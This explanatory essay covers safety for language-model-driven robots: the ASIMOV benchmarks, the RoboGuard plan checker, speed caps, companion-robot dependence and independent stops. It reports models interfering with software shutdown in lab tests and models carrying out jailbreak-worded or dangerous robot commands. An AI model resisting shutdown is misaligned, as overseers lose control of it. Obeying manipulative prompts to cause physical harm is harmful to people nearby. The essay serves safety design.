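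That score comes from the team's ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's answers with people's on whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some questions come from injury reports by American hospitals. The best score with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with a human-written constitution or none. The model's answers still differed from people's on about one question in six, where it either allowed something undesirable or rejected something acceptable.

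Amended rules tend to become more general. This helps because no fixed list can cover every case, but it leaves more to the model's judgement. Sermanet and colleagues deliberately gave the model bad values and found that long, detailed constitutions were more robust.

Later versions of the benchmark come closer to testing what a robot does. In *ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about the physical limits of a particular robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits and triggers a protective stop when somebody is too close. It also tests whether the model holds back tasks that the robot probably can't do and asks a person for help when an instruction is unclear.

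The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on 10 November 2026 and tests whether a model keeps to its safety rules when given prompts designed to make it break them. According to EconoTimes, Google reports 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 84.3%, because resisting manipulation is a different skill from recognising a hazard. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmbodiSafety* that tests of rule following don't adequately show whether a model understands the dangers around it.

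Other models have done much worse with real machines. In a test called RoboHarm, researchers asked three AI models controlling robot arms to carry out five dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. The result shows that a maker can't assume a capable model will refuse, though it doesn't contradict Google's score, because Gemini 4 Argon wasn't one of the three models tested.

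The same problem arose in another study, whose scenarios included helping an older adult at home. Every model in the study approved at least one command that could have caused serious harm, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*. The researchers called for independent safety certification like that in aviation.

### A separate plan checker

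A separate checker can catch an unsafe plan that the main model has accepted. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built one called RoboGuard. Its designer first writes general rules, such as "do not harm anyone". During operation, a second language model uses these rules and the robot's current map to write specific ones. This model never receives the user's instructions, so they cannot influence it directly.

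Suppose the map includes a nursery with a baby on the floor. The second model might write the rule "never go to the nursery". Ordinary software then checks the main model's plan step by step. If the plan is "hallway, nursery, kitchen", the software rejects it and substitutes one that obeys the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that this software enforces the specific rules whatever the main model proposes.

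Simulated tests of RoboGuard used 70 harmful requests, each in three kinds of surroundings. Without this checker, the only safeguard was the main model's own safety training.

| Type of harmful request | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Worded to get around the model's safety training | 92.3% | 2.3% |

The 92.3% is a worst case, so it is a poor guide to how a robot behaves when its owner gives it ordinary instructions. RoboGuard did not block any of the safe tasks in the test. In trials with a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 manipulated requests, every one of which had succeeded without RoboGuard.

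The proof doesn't cover the translation from general rules to specific ones, which is where the remaining failures arose. In some tests, the second model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In one set of tests, 4.3% of harmful requests succeeded when the model could reason step by step while translating the rules, compared with 12.8% when it had to answer immediately.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. When the team told the real robot to find a person and run into them, the checker did not intervene at first because nobody was on the map. Once the robot found the person, RoboGuard generated a new rule and blocked the collision. A toddler who runs around a corner may reach the robot before the map is updated. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their type of logic may not suit situations where the robot's motion is critical to safety. In those situations, the robot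 would still need a distance sensor and a reflex stop.

RoboGuard used GPT-4o for its checks, so a cheap robot would have to run such a checker on a server, along with its planner. If the connection fails, the robot loses both. It may still be carrying out an earlier plan, and then only a safeguard on the robot itself can stop it.

*LEASH* tested a similar combination of safety gates and a shared safety policy on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a physical robot. The combination lowered the measured risk for every model without reducing task success. However, *LEASH* found a "Human-Presence Gap" between the simulation and the physical robot, so the simulated results may not carry over to a room with people in it.

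### Why a speed cap holds whatever the model intends

Motor firmware can enforce a speed cap without interpreting any language. If the model requests speed *v* and the cap is *c*, the motors receive

min(v, c)

which is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose the model asks the Create 3 for 0.46 metres per second because it misunderstood its owner, or because somebody told it to hurry. With the default cap, the robot still drives at 0.306. The model's reasons have no effect on the comparison. Since the peak force of a collision is proportional to speed, the cap also limits how hard the robot can hit somebody.

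But a robot can do harm while moving slowly and gently. Sermanet and colleagues give the examples of putting a soft toy on a hot stove and serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. A robot could do either without exceeding its speed or force limits.

The rule "Do not frighten the child" is even harder to express as a limit. A robot that rolls out of a dark cupboard at 0.1 metres per second might terrify one child and delight another who is playing hide-and-seek. The right choice depends on the child, the game and what happened a minute ago. A language model can take these into account, though it will sometimes be wrong. In a cheap robot, it may be the only component that can apply the rule.

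The designer can combine fixed limits with the model's judgement by letting the model tighten a limit but never loosen it. The motors then receive the lowest of three speeds: the requested speed *v*, the model's temporary cap *s* and the fixed cap *c*. Near a nervous child, the model might set *s* to 0.1 metres per second. If the child is not nervous, the robot only moves more slowly than necessary. If the model fails to set *s*, the fixed cap still applies.

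This arrangement needs more care on a drone, where a stricter limit can be dangerous. A very low speed cap could leave the drone unable to fly against the wind. The autopilot should therefore reject a temporary cap that would prevent a safe return. It should also let the model request a hover or a landing but not a motor cut-off in midair.

### Harms that no motor limit touches

A companion robot can also harm someone without moving. An owner may become emotionally dependent on it, withdraw from other people or tell it things they later regret sharing. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would probably stop working because it relied on a remote language model. Losing Moxie could be painful for a child who had grown attached to it, even though the robot was physically safe.

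China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard on 2 December 2026 for humanoid robots that work closely with people, for example in childcare and elderly care. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the draft would require a one-touch control for a robot's emotional mode. Robots could not encourage emotional dependence, and users would have to agree before any intimate physical contact. Robots would also have to identify themselves as robots the whole time they are switched on. The ministry gave the public until 9 December to comment.

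Some of these requirements would work well as fixed rules. A maker could use a permanent label or light to show that the machine is a robot, and could build the emotional switch as a physical button that the language model cannot override. But a person has to press the button, and someone who has become dependent on the robot may be the least likely to do so.

The ban on encouraging dependence is much harder to turn into a threshold. Suppose a maker limits conversations to one hour a day. The limit would trigger falsely for a housebound owner who enjoys three hours of harmless conversation, but it wouldn't stop a robot from spending ten minutes begging its owner not to go out. A language model could check for such pleading, but it would miss some cases and flag some harmless conversations.

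Turning off the emotional mode could distress people if a familiar companion suddenly sounded cold. A gradual change, or a short explanation from the robot, might be kinder. The draft covers humanoids, so it presumably excludes a small desktop robot like Vector, although people can become attached to a robot of any shape.

### Keeping the stop outside the model's reach

A stop is dependable only if the language model cannot edit or delay it. In some laboratory tests, language models have interfered with a software shutdown, so a stop should work whatever the model outputs.

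A language model could change a limit by accident on a robot like the Create 3, which lets outside programs turn off its safeguards. For example, a model that writes its own control code might copy sample code in which somebody disabled the limits so that the robot could reverse. To prevent this, the motor processor should reject any command that loosens a limit unless a person at the robot confirms it by pressing a button or plugging in a cable.

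A stop that the model can't edit may still come too late if it has to wait for the model to finish an action. The companion robot in the earlier example needed a gap of 0.78 metres to stop before an approaching person reached it. If it started braking after 1 second instead of 0.1 seconds, it would need 2.1 metres, more than many hallways allow.

A language model can also trigger stops itself. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. This kind of stop could respond to hazards that a distance sensor misses, such as a child reaching for a hot pan. But the model has to recognise the danger and trigger the stop in time. In a test of locating key events in video, its timing was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That test did not measure how quickly it stops a robot, but an error of that size would be serious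 near a moving person.

A model's stop is best used as an addition to a reflex stop on the local processor. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Sermanet and colleagues propose a physically independent "safety brain" that would check every instruction between the main model and the motors. They did not build it, and it would still depend on a model's judgement because it would apply a written constitution. A simple reflex stop should therefore come after it, as the last check before the motors.

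The local processor also needs a timeout in case the model stops sending commands, like the one a drone uses when it loses its remote-control signal.

Makers can test whether the model can interfere with the reflex stop. An engineer triggers the stop while the model's server sends full-speed commands, then while it floods the robot with messages, and then while it sends nothing. If the robot's stopping distance from the same speed varies with what the server is doing, the stop is not independent of the model.
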